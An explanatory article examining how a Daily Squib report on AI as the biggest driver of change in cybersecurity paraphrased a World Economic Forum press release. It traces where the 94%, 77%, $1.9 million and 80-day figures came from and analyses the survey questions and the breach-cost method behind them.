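# The Daily Squib's report that AI is the biggest catalyst for change in cybersecurity, and the World Economic Forum study behind it

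## The Daily Squib article and the report it describes

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to steal, spy, extort or disrupt. Attackers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write deceptive messages and harmful software, and defenders use it to search for weaknesses and sort through warnings. On 4 May 2026 the World Economic Forum, the organisation near Geneva best known for its annual meeting in Davos, published *Empowering Defenders*, a white paper on defenders' use of AI. It worked on the paper with KPMG, an international accounting and consulting firm.

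Six days later the Daily Squib, a British satirical website, covered the white paper in *Artificial Intelligence Emerging as a Key Competitive Advantage in Cybersecurity* (2026). The article opened by claiming that people in cybersecurity now regard AI as the "single biggest catalyst for change". It says that 94% of cyber leaders see AI as a defining factor and 77% of organisations already use it in their cyber operations. It also says that businesses that use AI heavily cut the average cost of a data breach by up to $1.9 million and deal with the breach about 80 days sooner.

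The article is serious, though a reader who knows the site might suspect a joke. The white paper exists, the two people in the article hold the jobs described there, and all four numbers appear in the Forum's own documents. However, the writer credits the numbers to research that did not produce them.

### A satirical site with a straight story

The satire writer Aur Esenbel founded and edits the Daily Squib. Little else about Esenbel is public. *In a world of fake news, what happens to satire?*, a 2018 Big Issue feature on British satirical websites, introduced the editor as "a mysterious figure". The Daily Squib's *The Potent Bite of Juvenalian Satire* describes the site as "a satirical news website". Juvenalian satire, named after the Roman poet Juvenal, is the angry kind. Esenbel told the Big Issue that it does not have to be funny, so a lack of jokes would not by itself prove that a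 Squib item is sincere.

Not everything on the site is satire, though. Van Zandt (2016), in *The Daily Squib*, an entry for the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check updated in 2024, classes it as a "hybrid satire website" on which some stories are true. The front page in December 2025 fit that description. The top article, the Daily Squib's *How to Protect Yourself from Authoritarian Online Censorship*, was an earnest guide to software that hides a user's internet traffic, with discount links to one provider. Below it, the editor advertised an anthology and gave the site's founding date as 1 April 2007, April Fools' Day. Further down, a spoof study described a government gnome who hands workers' wages to the lazy.

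The Daily Squib filed the AI article under Sci/Tech with the dateline "GENEVA - Switzerland", in the style it also uses for its invented stories. Other recent posts included an offer of 1,000 free tickets for a hantavirus cruise and a report from London about a man with a one-bedroom home and 15 new tumble dryers.

When readers are confused about the Daily Squib, they usually mistake its satire for fact. Its 2008 spoof about the Ku Klux Klan endorsing Barack Obama spread as a rumour, and a line about controlling food that it invented for Henry Kissinger in 2011 was still circulating as a real quotation in 2023. With the AI article, readers may instead dismiss something genuine as satire. Finding the text that the writer worked from would show whether the article is genuine.

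### From press release to article

The whole Squib article paraphrases a World Economic Forum press release, *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026), dated 4 May. The Forum's phrase "biggest driver of change in the field" becomes "single biggest catalyst for change". In the release, Akshay Joshi, the head of the Forum's Centre for Cybersecurity, hopes that AI will "shift the balance towards defenders". The article drops the quotation marks and says Joshi thinks it could "tip the balance in favour of defenders".

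The facts also appear in the same order. Both texts go from the percentages to the race with criminals, then to the savings on breaches, Joshi's comment, an earlier Forum publication from 2025, and examples from KPMG, Accenture and IBM. Laurent Gobbi of KPMG comes next, and the 20 case studies come later. Both texts end with a note headed "About Cyber Frontiers: AI & Cyber", which describes the Forum programme behind the work. The Squib's rewrite also repeats the release's mistake of calling the white paper "AI and Cyber: Empowering Defenders", which is the name of the initiative whose members the Forum thanks in the acknowledgements.

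The origin of the word "catalyst" is less certain. The release has "driver" on the New Zealand site Scoop, the financial news site Mondo Visione and the Middle Eastern business site Zawya. But ITEdgeNews, an African technology site, already had "single most powerful catalyst for change" on 4 May, in text that otherwise follows the release almost word for word. The Squib's writer may have seen that version or chosen the same synonym independently. No copy of the release itself contains the word, so it most likely came from editors rather than the Forum.

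Swapping "driver" for "catalyst" does no harm. Two other changes along the way matter more:

- In the white paper, AI is the most significant driver of change "according to 94% of survey respondents". That is an opinion, with its holders named. In the release the World Economic Forum turned it into a flat statement that AI *is* the biggest driver, "according to a new World Economic Forum report". The Squib's "is now regarded as" happens to bring back some of the original meaning.
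- In the white paper, one company, Accenture, has hundreds of thousands of websites that anyone on the internet can reach. In the release this has become a remark about "enterprise" systems in general. In the Daily Squib it is a statement about businesses, whose internet-facing assets are "often" that numerous. Most businesses have nothing of the kind.

Other outlets altered the release as little as the Daily Squib did, or less. *AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* carries the byline of a reporter, Chakraborty, but its opening is the Forum's own wording plus the release date. The Indian news agency ANI did more work. Its 9 May story, which the Tribune ran as *Cybersecurity entering AI-vs-AI era as attackers, defenders deploy autonomous systems* (2026), gives the white paper's correct title and takes a different angle. These reports carry various dates in May, or none, but all concern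 the same document, which the Forum released on 4 May 2026.

### How the Forum and KPMG made the white paper

The World Economic Forum describes the white paper as practical guidance for executives and for chief information security officers, the managers responsible for an organisation's cybersecurity. About half of it consists of case studies. The rest advises organisations adopting AI to link it to business goals, check that data and staff are ready, run a pilot, then expand and keep monitoring. Some of this advice is more cautious than the press release, such as the suggestion that security chiefs first ask whether ordinary automation would do the job more cheaply and with less risk. The Forum also notes that smaller organisations, governments and charities lag behind large companies in using AI, but it left this out of the press release, so the Squib's readers did not see it.

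The Forum's partner organisations submitted all 20 case studies. Each names the organisation that submitted it and follows the same template of challenge, solution and impact. The Forum also held workshops and one-to-one interviews involving 105 people from 84 organisations in 15 industries.

KPMG co-published the report, and four of the seven lead authors work there. The other three, including Joshi, work for the Forum. Gobbi and Joshi both signed the foreword, so the only two people the Squib quotes or paraphrases speak for the publishers. The second case study is also about KPMG. It reports a 25% gain in "operational efficiency" from a chatbot for KPMG's threat analysts but does not define the term.

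Many of the other contributors also sell security products, services or advice. They include the companies behind ten of the 20 case studies: Rubrik, KPMG, Microsoft, Accenture, Check Point, Google, IBM, Cybervergent, Dream and Batuta. IBM's case study is about the system that runs the security monitoring it sells to clients. Eight more case studies come from companies that mainly protect themselves, such as the banks Santander and ING and the oil producers Aramco and Repsol, and two come from public bodies in Canada and Dubai. The list of people thanked includes staff of the security vendors CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Darktrace, officials from the British, German and Singaporean cybersecurity agencies, and researchers from Berkeley and MIT.

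Vendors supplied some of the background statistics too. The figure that 88% of security teams save time with AI comes from Darktrace, which sells AI security software. The figure that 76% of security professionals felt exhausted in 2025 comes from Sophos, another vendor. The share of enterprises investing in AI agents comes from a KPMG report.

The case studies are decent evidence that large organisations have used AI for real security tasks, and they often explain specifically how. They are poor evidence of what a typical organisation would gain, because partners chose which projects to submit and measured the results themselves, and the Forum describes no outside check on those measurements. All 20 cases report success, so they cannot show how often such projects fail.

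### The terms and the six functions

An attacker can get into an organisation through its machines or its people. The way in through a machine is usually a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its settings that an attacker can use. One example is a login page that asks for a password but no second proof of identity. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability, or the act of using one. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. After a vulnerability is discovered, someone has to write a patch, and the exploit keeps working at each organisation that runs the software until that organisation installs the patch.

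The *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can reach an organisation's systems. It grows with each new website, laptop, cloud account and supplier connection. The defender has to watch all of these points while an attacker needs only one, and the Forum lists this imbalance among its reasons for using AI.

Attackers who get in through a person often use *phishing*, a message or web page that poses as something trustworthy to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful file. Because phishing doesn't require a software flaw, the bank Santander trained a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to look for psychological tactics in a message, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, as well as suspicious addresses.

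Large organisations have a *security operations centre* (SOC), the team that watches their systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An *alert* is an automatic warning that something looks wrong, such as a login from an unusual country or a sudden download of thousands of files. Many alerts have innocent explanations, and a person or a piece of software has to decide which ones do.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. A plain chatbot only answers questions, such as what a security alert means, while an agent can look up where the traffic behind the alert came from, compare it with known attacks and block the sender. The data security company Rubrik uses three agents in sequence on its own products. The first reads the design documents and lists the security risks, the second checks whether developers have dealt with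 those risks in the code, and the third compiles a report that managers use to decide whether the product can go on sale.

The white paper counts both Dubai's phishing filter and Rubrik's agents as AI, though the filter uses a much older and narrower technique. It is a machine-learning program trained on more than a million web addresses to recognise malicious pages. A statement that an organisation "uses AI in cybersecurity" could refer to either kind of system.

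The Forum organised the cases using the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework, which divides defence into six functions.

| Function | What it covers | Organisations with a case study under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Managing risk, and keeping security in line with the law and business needs | Rubrik |
| Identify | Listing systems and finding out where they are at risk | KPMG, Microsoft, Accenture, Repsol, Check Point |
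| Protect | Safeguards that prevent attacks or limit the damage | Google, AXIS Capital, Dubai Electronic Security Center |
| Detect | Watching for suspicious activity and breaches | Allianz, Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Santander, IBM, Cybervergent, Aramco, ING |
| Respond | Containing an attack and informing those it affects | Petronas, Standard Chartered, Dream, Batuta |
| Recover | Restoring normal operations and strengthening systems afterwards | None |

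The World Economic Forum acknowledges that the sorting is rough, because many cases belong under more than one heading. Even so, 12 of the 20 cases fall under identify and detect, and none fall under recover, the stage at which a company gets its systems running again after an attack. The Forum describes most uses of AI in recovery as "largely conceptual" or at an early stage, yet on its web page for the white paper it promises to show AI at work "across the cybersecurity lifecycle".

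### Where the headline numbers come from

Near the end of its article, the Daily Squib says the findings "are based on 20 real-world case studies", together with the interviews and workshops. This is wrong for the four numbers at the top of the article, none of which came from a case study, an interview or a workshop.

The 94% and the 77% come from a survey that the World Economic Forum ran from August to October 2025 for another publication, *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which it wrote with the consulting firm Accenture. The Forum had already published the 94% on 12 January in a press release, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026). The survey had been closed for more than six months when the Squib presented the 94% as the finding of a new report. The $1.9 million and the 80 days come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. Only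 the smaller figures further down, on efficiency at KPMG, website checks at Accenture and investigations at IBM, come from the case studies.

The mistake is understandable because the World Economic Forum's release gave all four numbers without a source, then said that the report "draws on" the case studies, interviews and workshops. That is true of the report as a whole, but anyone who read only the release would connect the numbers to that research. The white paper credits the 94% to the Outlook survey in its text and gives sources for the other three figures in endnotes. *WEF Report Maps AI's Role in Cybersecurity*, a summary in the trade publication IDM that follows the white paper more closely, credited the 94% correctly.

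The error makes different kinds of evidence look like a single investigation with 105 participants, in which each number supports the others. A survey records what people in the field believe. A study of breach costs compares organisations that differ in many ways besides their use of AI. A case study is one organisation's account of its own project.

It also hides how few organizations produced the evidence. Accenture co-wrote the survey report, IBM published the breach study, and KPMG co-wrote the white paper. All three sell cybersecurity services and submitted case studies, and their case studies are the three that the Forum highlighted in its press release. Every statistic about AI's use or benefits in the Squib's article therefore comes either from one of these firms or from a Forum publication that one of them co-wrote.

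## What the survey behind the 94 per cent figure asked

The 94 per cent figure comes from one multiple-choice question about technologies, which the World Economic Forum put to 804 people in the late summer of 2025. Respondents could choose up to three of seven answers, and 94 per cent included AI. They could choose only technologies and did not have to say which of their choices mattered most, so the finding is narrower than the claim that AI is the biggest driver of change in cybersecurity.

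### Who answered

The World Economic Forum ran the survey from 25 August to 1 October 2025 and received 873 responses from 99 countries. It used eight questions about respondents' backgrounds to decide who was qualified, which left 804 people from 92 countries. The Forum does not say what made someone unqualified. The questionnaire had 19 questions for everyone and two more for people in private companies. The Forum used generative AI to translate it from English into five other languages and had people revise the translations. It also ran focus groups with 52 people and polled the audience at a meeting in October.

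The 804 respondents included 316 chief information security officers (39%), 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives, such as chief risk officers and chief technology officers. The other 260, about a third, presumably include the academics, civil society workers and public-sector security leaders whom the Forum also mentions. The press release's term for the respondents, "cyber leaders", is loose and fits the chief information security officers best. The Forum does not break the 94% down by role.

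The report also does not explain how the World Economic Forum found these people, how many it invited, or whether it accepted more than one response from the same organisation. In the acknowledgements, the Forum thanks 14 bodies for contributing to the survey, including ISC2, which certifies security professionals; the European Cyber Security Organisation, an industry association; and Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority. These bodies may have passed the questionnaire on to members and contacts, which would help explain how it reached 92 countries, or they may have contributed in another way, such as commenting on drafts.

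Nothing suggests that the 804 respondents were a random sample, so the margin of error that a random sample would give the 94% figure, about two percentage points, does not apply. People who fill in a Forum questionnaire about cybersecurity probably follow the subject more closely than most, and probably work for organisations that have the money to take it seriously. The results are decent evidence of what such people think, but not of what share of all security managers would agree, and still less of what share of all organisations uses AI.

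### Seven technologies, up to three choices

The question was which technologies "will most significantly affect cybersecurity in the next 12 months". The World Economic Forum reports the answers as follows.

| Technology | Respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 94% |
| Cloud technologies | 61% |
| Quantum technologies | 37% |
| Autonomous systems and robotics | 26% |
| Decentralised technologies, such as blockchain | 20% |
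| Space technologies, such as satellite communication | 9% |
| Other disruptive technologies | 3% |

The percentages add up to 250, so respondents chose two and a half technologies on average. If they had chosen that many at random, each option would have received about 36%. Quantum technologies received about that share, cloud received much more, and AI was far ahead of both. AI led cloud by 33 points, and only a very large bias in recruitment could reverse that lead. We can be fairly confident that people like the respondents would choose AI more often than any other technology on the list.

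We cannot conclude that 94% of respondents ranked AI first. The 94% includes anyone who thought the cloud mattered most, quantum computing second and AI third. Respondents could tick up to three options and ticked 2.5 on average, so at most about a quarter ticked just one, and no more than that can have singled out AI. The other three quarters or more ticked two or three, and the Forum has no record of which they would have put first. AI may well have been the favourite for most of them, but we cannot tell from this question.

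The list also included only technologies, so a respondent who expected criminal gangs, a war or a new law to change cybersecurity most had no suitable option.

The AI option was very broad, covering generative AI, AI agents, malicious use of AI, and AI-driven detection and response. A bank's security chief who feared fake video calls from criminals would have ticked the same box as one who was pleased with a new detection tool. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show whether AI favours defenders, although the Forum used it in a press release with "competitive advantage" in its title.

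### What came top in other questions

In the same publication, the World Economic Forum calls geopolitics "the top factor influencing overall cyber risk mitigation strategies". This is based on a different question, about what organisations take into account when they plan how to reduce cyber risk. Respondents could tick everything that applied, and 64% ticked geopolitically motivated attacks, such as espionage or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Disinformation came second with 49%. AI was not an option. It came first with 94% in the other question, which did not list geopolitics, so comparing that figure with the 64% would be meaningless.

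In answer to another question, 66% of respondents said that geopolitical volatility had changed their organisation's cybersecurity strategy. Among organisations with more than 100,000 employees, the figure was 91%. A headline calling geopolitics the biggest driver of change in cybersecurity would arguably have had better support than the one about AI, because these respondents were reporting a change that had already happened, while the AI question asked for a forecast. The Forum published no matching figure for strategies that AI had changed.

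AI also ranks lower when the question is about risk. The World Economic Forum asked respondents which cyber risks worried them most. Chief information security officers put ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) first, supply chain disruption second and the exploitation of software vulnerabilities third. "AI vulnerabilities" did not make their top three, but chief executives put it second, behind fraud and phishing. These rankings don't contradict the 94% figure, because AI could make ransomware and phishing much worse without being listed as a separate worry, but they do show how much the top answer depends on the options offered.

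The Forum also highlights that chief executives of highly resilient organisations rank AI vulnerabilities first. The percentages it gives for this group elsewhere are all consistent with a total of 27 people. In a group that small, two or three different answers could change the ranking.

### From the question to the headline

Between the questionnaire and the Daily Squib, the result went through three Forum texts and lost a qualification at almost every step.

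| Text | Wording | Change from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question, August to October 2025 | Up to three technologies that "will most significantly affect cybersecurity in the next 12 months" | |
| Outlook, January 2026 | 94% expect AI to be "the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity in the year ahead" | No mention that the list held only technologies or that people could pick three |
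| White paper, 4 May 2026 | 94% call AI "the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity" | No time limit, so a forecast becomes a description |
| Press release, 4 May 2026 | AI "is the biggest driver of change in the field" | An opinion becomes a fact |
| Daily Squib, 10 May 2026 | AI is "now regarded as the single biggest catalyst for change" | An opinion again, but with "single" added |

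The first change distorted the finding most, and the Forum made it when summarising its own survey. The question let people name three technologies, but the summary refers to one most significant driver. Anyone who read the summary without the chart would have repeated the mistake in good faith. Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF*, a trade-press story about the Outlook, also reports that 94% of respondents chose AI as the "single biggest driver of change". The Squib's writer worked from a press release two steps further on and had even less chance of noticing the mistake.

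The white paper also dropped the time limit, a less noticeable change. Respondents were predicting what would happen up to the autumn of 2026. By May, when the white paper appeared, much of that period had passed and the Forum could have compared the prediction with events, but it repeated the prediction in the present tense.

The World Economic Forum also wrote in its press release that 94% see AI as "a defining force", and the Squib article has "a defining factor". Several things can be defining at once, so this wording is much closer to what people ticked than the claim about the biggest driver in the sentence before it. It would be accurate to write that 94% of 804 respondents included AI when asked to name up to three technologies that would most affect cybersecurity over the next year.

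### "Fastest-growing" and "primary barrier"

The Forum overstated at least two other results from the survey in much the same way.

The survey question listed seven cyber risks and asked whether each had increased, decreased or stayed the same over the past year. For AI vulnerabilities, 87% of respondents answered that the risk had increased. The World Economic Forum says these respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as "the fastest-growing cyber risk" of 2025, but the question did not ask which risk was growing fastest. The share reporting an increase was 77% for fraud and phishing, 65% for supply chain disruption, 58% for the exploitation of software vulnerabilities, 54% for ransomware, 32% for insider threats and 28% for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic.

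These percentages measure how many respondents noticed an increase, not how large it was. Suppose that one risk grows by 5% everywhere and every respondent notices, while another doubles at half of the organisations and stays flat at the rest. The first risk would score 100% and the second 50%, although the second grew far more. Respondents could also say that all seven risks had increased without saying which grew fastest. The answers support the claim that more people saw an increase in AI vulnerabilities than in any other risk on the list. Respondents were not asked about pace, so their answers don't support the remark in the Outlook's executive summary that these vulnerabilities are accelerating "at an unprecedented pace".

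The second overstatement is in the white paper, where the World Economic Forum writes that 54% of organisations identify a shortage of skilled talent as "the primary barrier to adoption". Respondents could tick every hurdle their organisation faced in using AI for cybersecurity, and they did not have to say which was the main one. Insufficient knowledge or skills came first with 54%, followed by the need for a person to validate the AI's responses (41%) and uncertainty about risk (39%). About a third ticked a lack of funds, and about a third an unclear business case. The five percentages add up to 203, so respondents ticked about two of these five hurdles each on average.

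The white paper's wording also changes the problem. The survey option, "insufficient knowledge and/or skills", could describe a capable team that has not yet learned to use AI tools, while a shortage of skilled talent sounds like a failure to find people to hire. An executive might respond to the first with a training course and to the second with a recruitment budget. The Outlook more carefully calls limited knowledge and skills "a key obstacle", which is what the answers show.

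### Why 66% and 94% do not make a trend

AI's share appears to rise dramatically between editions. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which uses a survey from the autumn of 2024, AI received 66% on a nearly identical question, compared with 94% a year later.

The earlier question evidently allowed only one choice. Its seven answers were AI with 66%, the convergence of office computing with industrial control systems with 13%, cloud with 11%, quantum with 4%, decentralised technologies with 3%, and satellites and "other" with 2% each. These add up to 101%, as rounded figures can when each respondent picks one option. The later answers add up to 250%, so respondents must have been able to pick several. This change of format would also explain why nearly all the other technologies seem to have surged, with cloud going from 11% to 61% and quantum from 4%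 to 37%. Taking the rise for AI at face value would mean also accepting that interest in quantum technology grew ninefold in a year.

The options changed too. The Forum removed the convergence of office and industrial systems, which had come second, and added autonomous systems and robotics. It also extended the description of AI to include agents. The sample grew from 321 qualified respondents to 804.

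The 66% figure from 2024 is better evidence than the 94% on whether experts consider AI the most important technology in cybersecurity. Respondents in 2024 could name only one technology, and AI finished 53 points ahead of the runner-up. That result comes much closer to supporting the words "single biggest", although it too covers only technologies, and it describes opinion in 2024. The 2025 survey didn't ask for a single choice, so the share who would have picked AI alone that year could be higher or lower than 66%.

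The Forum was not consistent about the 66% either. In most places it correctly describes the figure as the share of respondents who expected AI to have the most significant impact, but in one graphic it describes it as the share who believe that AI "will affect cybersecurity in the next 12 months". That would mean a third of respondents expected AI to have no effect.

A sounder comparison between the two editions is the share of respondents whose organisation has a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment, which rose from 37% to 64%. The wording of the question stayed the same, but the later edition offered more answers. In that edition, 40% said their organisation checks periodically, 24% said it checks once, 29% said it has no process and 7% did not know. The Forum does not describe how the two samples compare, so part of the rise could come from surveying different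 people. Still, 27 points is a large difference, and at least some organisations probably did become more careful.

### What the 77% counts

The other survey figure in the Squib's article is that 77% of organisations use AI in their cyber operations. The headline wording is close to the survey's, but the question was broad. Respondents were asked whether their organisation had "implemented any AI-enabled tools to fulfil its cybersecurity objectives", so they could answer yes if it had implemented just one.

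Those who said yes could tick up to three uses:

- detecting phishing and other email threats, 52%
- detecting and responding to intrusions or unusual activity, 46%
- automating security operations, 43%
- analysing users' behaviour, for instance to catch a dishonest employee, 40%
- gathering intelligence on threats and ranking risks, 39%
- other purposes, 8%

In its text, the World Economic Forum names phishing, intrusions and user behaviour as the primary uses, and so skips automation, which came third.

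It is also unclear whether these percentages are shares of all organisations or only of those with AI tools. The World Economic Forum's white paper treats them as shares of all organisations. If that is right, organisations with AI tools ticked an average of 2.96 uses each, almost the maximum, and many probably had more uses than they could list. But if the percentages refer only to organisations with AI tools, about 40% of all organisations use AI against phishing, not 52%.

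Adoption varies with the type of organisation. It was 93% among companies with annual revenue above $5.5 billion, 83% among medium-sized companies and 78% among those below $250 million. In the public sector it was 70%, and among non-governmental organisations 45%. The gap between large and small companies is 15 points, less than half the 33-point gap between small companies and non-governmental organisations, although the white paper describes adoption as "closely tied to organizational size and resources".

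The "small" category includes both a shop with six employees and a company with revenue of $200 million a year, which may well have its own security team. The Forum does not say how many very small businesses took part, but there were probably few, given how specialised the questionnaire was. The 78% therefore can't be taken as a figure for small businesses in the ordinary sense.

Uses of AI also vary by industry. Among respondents with AI tools, 80% of those in materials and infrastructure use them against phishing, 69% of those in energy use them to detect intrusions, and 59% of those in manufacturing, supply chains and transport use them to automate security operations. The Forum attributes this to the different risks each industry faces. That is plausible, but without the number of respondents in each industry, readers cannot tell how much of the variation is due to chance.

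Having a tool is little indication of how much an organisation relies on it. An office that pays for email with a built-in AI filter can answer yes, and so can Rubrik with its three agents. Software companies often add AI features in routine updates, as the World Economic Forum points out, so some organisations may have acquired AI tools without deciding to. Others may have answered no because they did not know their software contained AI. The question did not cover how much of the security work AI does, how often staff act on its output, or whether it has stopped any attacks.

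Other answers in the survey suggest that many adopters are still at an early stage. While 77% of respondents said their organisation had an AI tool in its defences, 54% reported insufficient knowledge or skills to deploy AI for security. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% of respondents must have reported both. Similarly, 36% said their organisation had no process for checking that AI tools are secure before deployment, or did not know of one. At least 13% of respondents must therefore work for an organisation that uses AI in its security without, as far as they know, having such a process.

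## How the saving of $1.9 million per breach was calculated

The $1.9 million and the 80 days in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) are differences between group averages. The average breach cost $3.62 million among organisations that used "AI and automation" extensively in their security, and $5.52 million among those that used neither. IBM calls the difference a saving, although nobody measured what either group would have paid with different tools.

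The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, recruits the organisations and interviews their staff. IBM sponsors the research, analyses the results and publishes them. IBM also sells AI security products, so it benefits from reporting a large saving. That doesn't make the number wrong, and IBM is fairly open about the method's weaknesses.

### From interviews to a cost per breach

For the 2025 edition, Ponemon recruited 600 organisations from 17 industries and 16 countries or regions that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Ponemon recruits a different set every year and tries to match the previous mix of industries, locations, staff numbers and breach sizes. Its researchers held 3,470 interviews with people who knew about their organisation's breach and its costs, such as security managers and heads of finance.

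IBM's study covers only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, where a record is the information about one person or account. The $1.9 million therefore does not apply to a company that loses the data of millions of customers.

The researchers list what an organisation had to do because of the breach and put a cost on each activity, a method called activity-based costing. They count four kinds of cost.

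| Cost | What it includes | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigations, audits, crisis management, reports to executives | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Revenue lost while systems are down, departing customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring for victims, legal costs, fines, discounts | $1.20 million |
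| Notification | Informing victims and regulators, hiring outside experts | $0.39 million |

These add up to $4.44 million, the average for all 600 organisations. The amounts come from interviews, not company accounts. For each category, interviewees picked a value on a number line instead of stating an exact figure. IBM says this protected confidentiality and persuaded more organisations to take part. Interviewees also gave a separate estimate of indirect costs and lost opportunities.

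Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. A company knows what it paid its forensic investigators, but it can only guess how many customers would have stayed without the breach. Lost business makes up nearly a third of the total. IBM warns that extrapolating costs may introduce bias and that interviewees may have given inaccurate answers.

IBM also warns that the sample is not statistical, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the $1.9 million. Ponemon did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had cheaper or costlier breaches. IBM believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2019) calls its sample "non-scientific" in a footnote and cautions that the findings may not apply to other organisations.

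### Extensive use, limited use and none

IBM divided the 600 organisations into three groups by how much they said they used AI and automation in security.

| Use of AI and automation | Share of organisations | Days to identify the breach | Days to contain it | Breach lifecycle | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive | 32% | 153 | 51 | 204 days | $3.62 million |
| Limited | 40% | 183 | 60 | 243 days | about $4.3 million |
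| None | 28% | 212 | 72 | 284 days | $5.52 million |

The *breach lifecycle* is the time from the start of a breach until the organisation has identified and contained it. Subtracting the first row from the last gives 80 days and $1.9 million. Of the 80 days, 59 come from identifying the breach sooner and 21 from containing it faster. IBM's cost comparison omits the middle group, whose average cost must be about $4.3 million for the overall average to be $4.44 million.

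The $1.9 million saving compares organisations that used AI and automation extensively with those that used none, which made up a little over a quarter of the sample. Extensive users paid only $0.82 million less than the average organisation in the study, and about $0.7 million less than limited users.

IBM gives no threshold for "extensive" use, so two companies with the same tools could have put themselves in different groups. The label also covers ordinary automation, such as a script that locks an account after ten wrong passwords. IBM's closest figure for AI alone comes from comparing organisations by their use of "AI-driven and ML-driven insights" (ML is machine learning). Breaches cost an average of $3.85 million at organisations with high use and $4.90 million at those with low use or none, a difference of $1.05 million, which is a little over half of the $1.9 million.

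In the white paper, the World Economic Forum left out "automation" and the comparison group, and so attributed the whole $1.9 million to "using AI extensively". In the press release, the Forum added "up to", which the Squib repeated. "Up to" suggests a maximum, but IBM published a difference between averages, so individual organisations could have saved more or less than that, or nothing.

### Why the gap may not come from AI

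Organisations that use a lot of AI probably differ from the rest in other ways. They may have more money, better staff, newer computers or managers who take security seriously, and any of these could make a breach cheaper.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that breaches cost $3 million at well-run firms and $6 million at all others, whatever tools they use. Suppose also that 80% of heavy AI users are well run, compared with 20% of non-users. The averages are then:

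- heavy users: 0.8 × $3 million + 0.2 × $6 million = $3.6 million
- non-users: 0.2 × $3 million + 0.8 × $6 million = $5.4 million

In this example, the gap is $1.8 million, almost the same as IBM's, even though AI had no effect. A badly run firm that bought the tools would still pay $6 million for its next breach. A researcher could find the mistake by comparing heavy users with non-users among well-run firms only, where both groups pay $3 million. IBM published no such comparison. It acknowledges that it left out organisational characteristics and cannot tell how far they would explain the results.

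Other numbers in the same report suggest something like this is happening. Organisations with few or no security skills shortages had breaches costing $3.65 million, against $5.22 million for those with serious shortages. AI products need not have caused any of that $1.57 million gap. Organisations that build security checks into software development from the start, an approach called DevSecOps, had breaches that cost $1.13 million less than those at organisations that do little or none of this. The gap for software that collects and analyses security records from across a network was $0.92 million.

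Together with the $1.05 million for AI insights and the $1.9 million for AI and automation, these gaps come to $6.57 million, which is more than even the non-users' average cost per breach. They must therefore overlap heavily, probably because many of the same organisations have skilled staff, good development practices and AI tools.

IBM also estimated separately how each of 30 factors related to the cost of a breach. Breaches at organisations with "quantum security tools" cost about $197,000 less than average. These tools mainly protect against future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. No such machine existed when these breaches happened, so the tools are unlikely to have saved much money in 2024. A likelier explanation is that organisations that can afford to prepare for a distant threat are also good at handling current ones. Generative AI security tools were associated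 with a smaller reduction of about $163,000, which was also less than the figure for staff training.

The bias could also run the other way. The average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and $1.22 million in Brazil, so if American organisations used more AI than Brazilian ones, the raw comparison would make AI look less useful than it is. Comparing organisations within one country avoids this problem but leaves very small groups. In a release about its British results, IBM (2025) put the difference in breach lifecycle between extensive users and non-users at 42 days, about half the global figure. Only 8% of the sample, or about 48 organisations, was British, so a few different participants could easily have changed that difference.

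### The case for a real saving

Still, AI probably saves some money. If software spots an intruder weeks earlier, the intruder has less time to copy data or disrupt systems, and investigators have less activity to reconstruct. In the 2025 study, breaches with a lifecycle under 200 days cost $3.87 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.01 million. Breaches discovered by an organisation's own security team cost $4.18 million, against $5.08 million for those revealed by the attacker.

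These are also correlations, since a complicated breach may both take longer to resolve and cost more. But the mechanism is plausible, and limited users fall between the other two groups on both time and cost. That pattern would appear if the tools helped, but also if better-run organisations bought more of them.

The gap also recurs from year to year. Digitalisation World's *Security AI and automation lowers data breach cost* (2024) gives the previous edition's averages as $3.84 million for extensive users and $5.72 million for non-users, a difference of $1.88 million. Ponemon studies different organisations each time, so a gap of nearly the same size in several samples is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap would also recur if well-run organisations adopted AI sooner than others, because every edition would share that bias.

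IBM also attributes the fall in the overall average cost, from $4.88 million to $4.44 million, to faster containment with AI. The averages for the two groups give little support for this. Between the two editions, costs fell by $220,000 for extensive users and by $200,000 for non-users, so whatever made breaches cheaper helped organisations without the tools almost as much. The share of extensive users also barely changed, rising from 31% to 32%.

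### The 2026 edition

IBM published the next edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), in July 2026, nearly three months after the white paper. The report covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and it puts the saving at $1.93 million. It still compares organisations that use AI and automation extensively with those that use neither. The averages behind the figure are in *Policy without control* (2026), an article on the legal technology news site ComplexDiscovery.

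| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisations with extensive use | 32% | 36% |
| Average cost, extensive use | $3.62 million | $4.00 million |
| Average cost, no use | $5.52 million | $5.93 million |
| **Gap in cost** | **$1.90 million** | **$1.93 million** |
| Breach lifecycle, extensive use | 204 days | 215 days |
| Breach lifecycle, no use | 284 days | 280 days |
| **Gap in breach lifecycle** | **80 days** | **65 days** |

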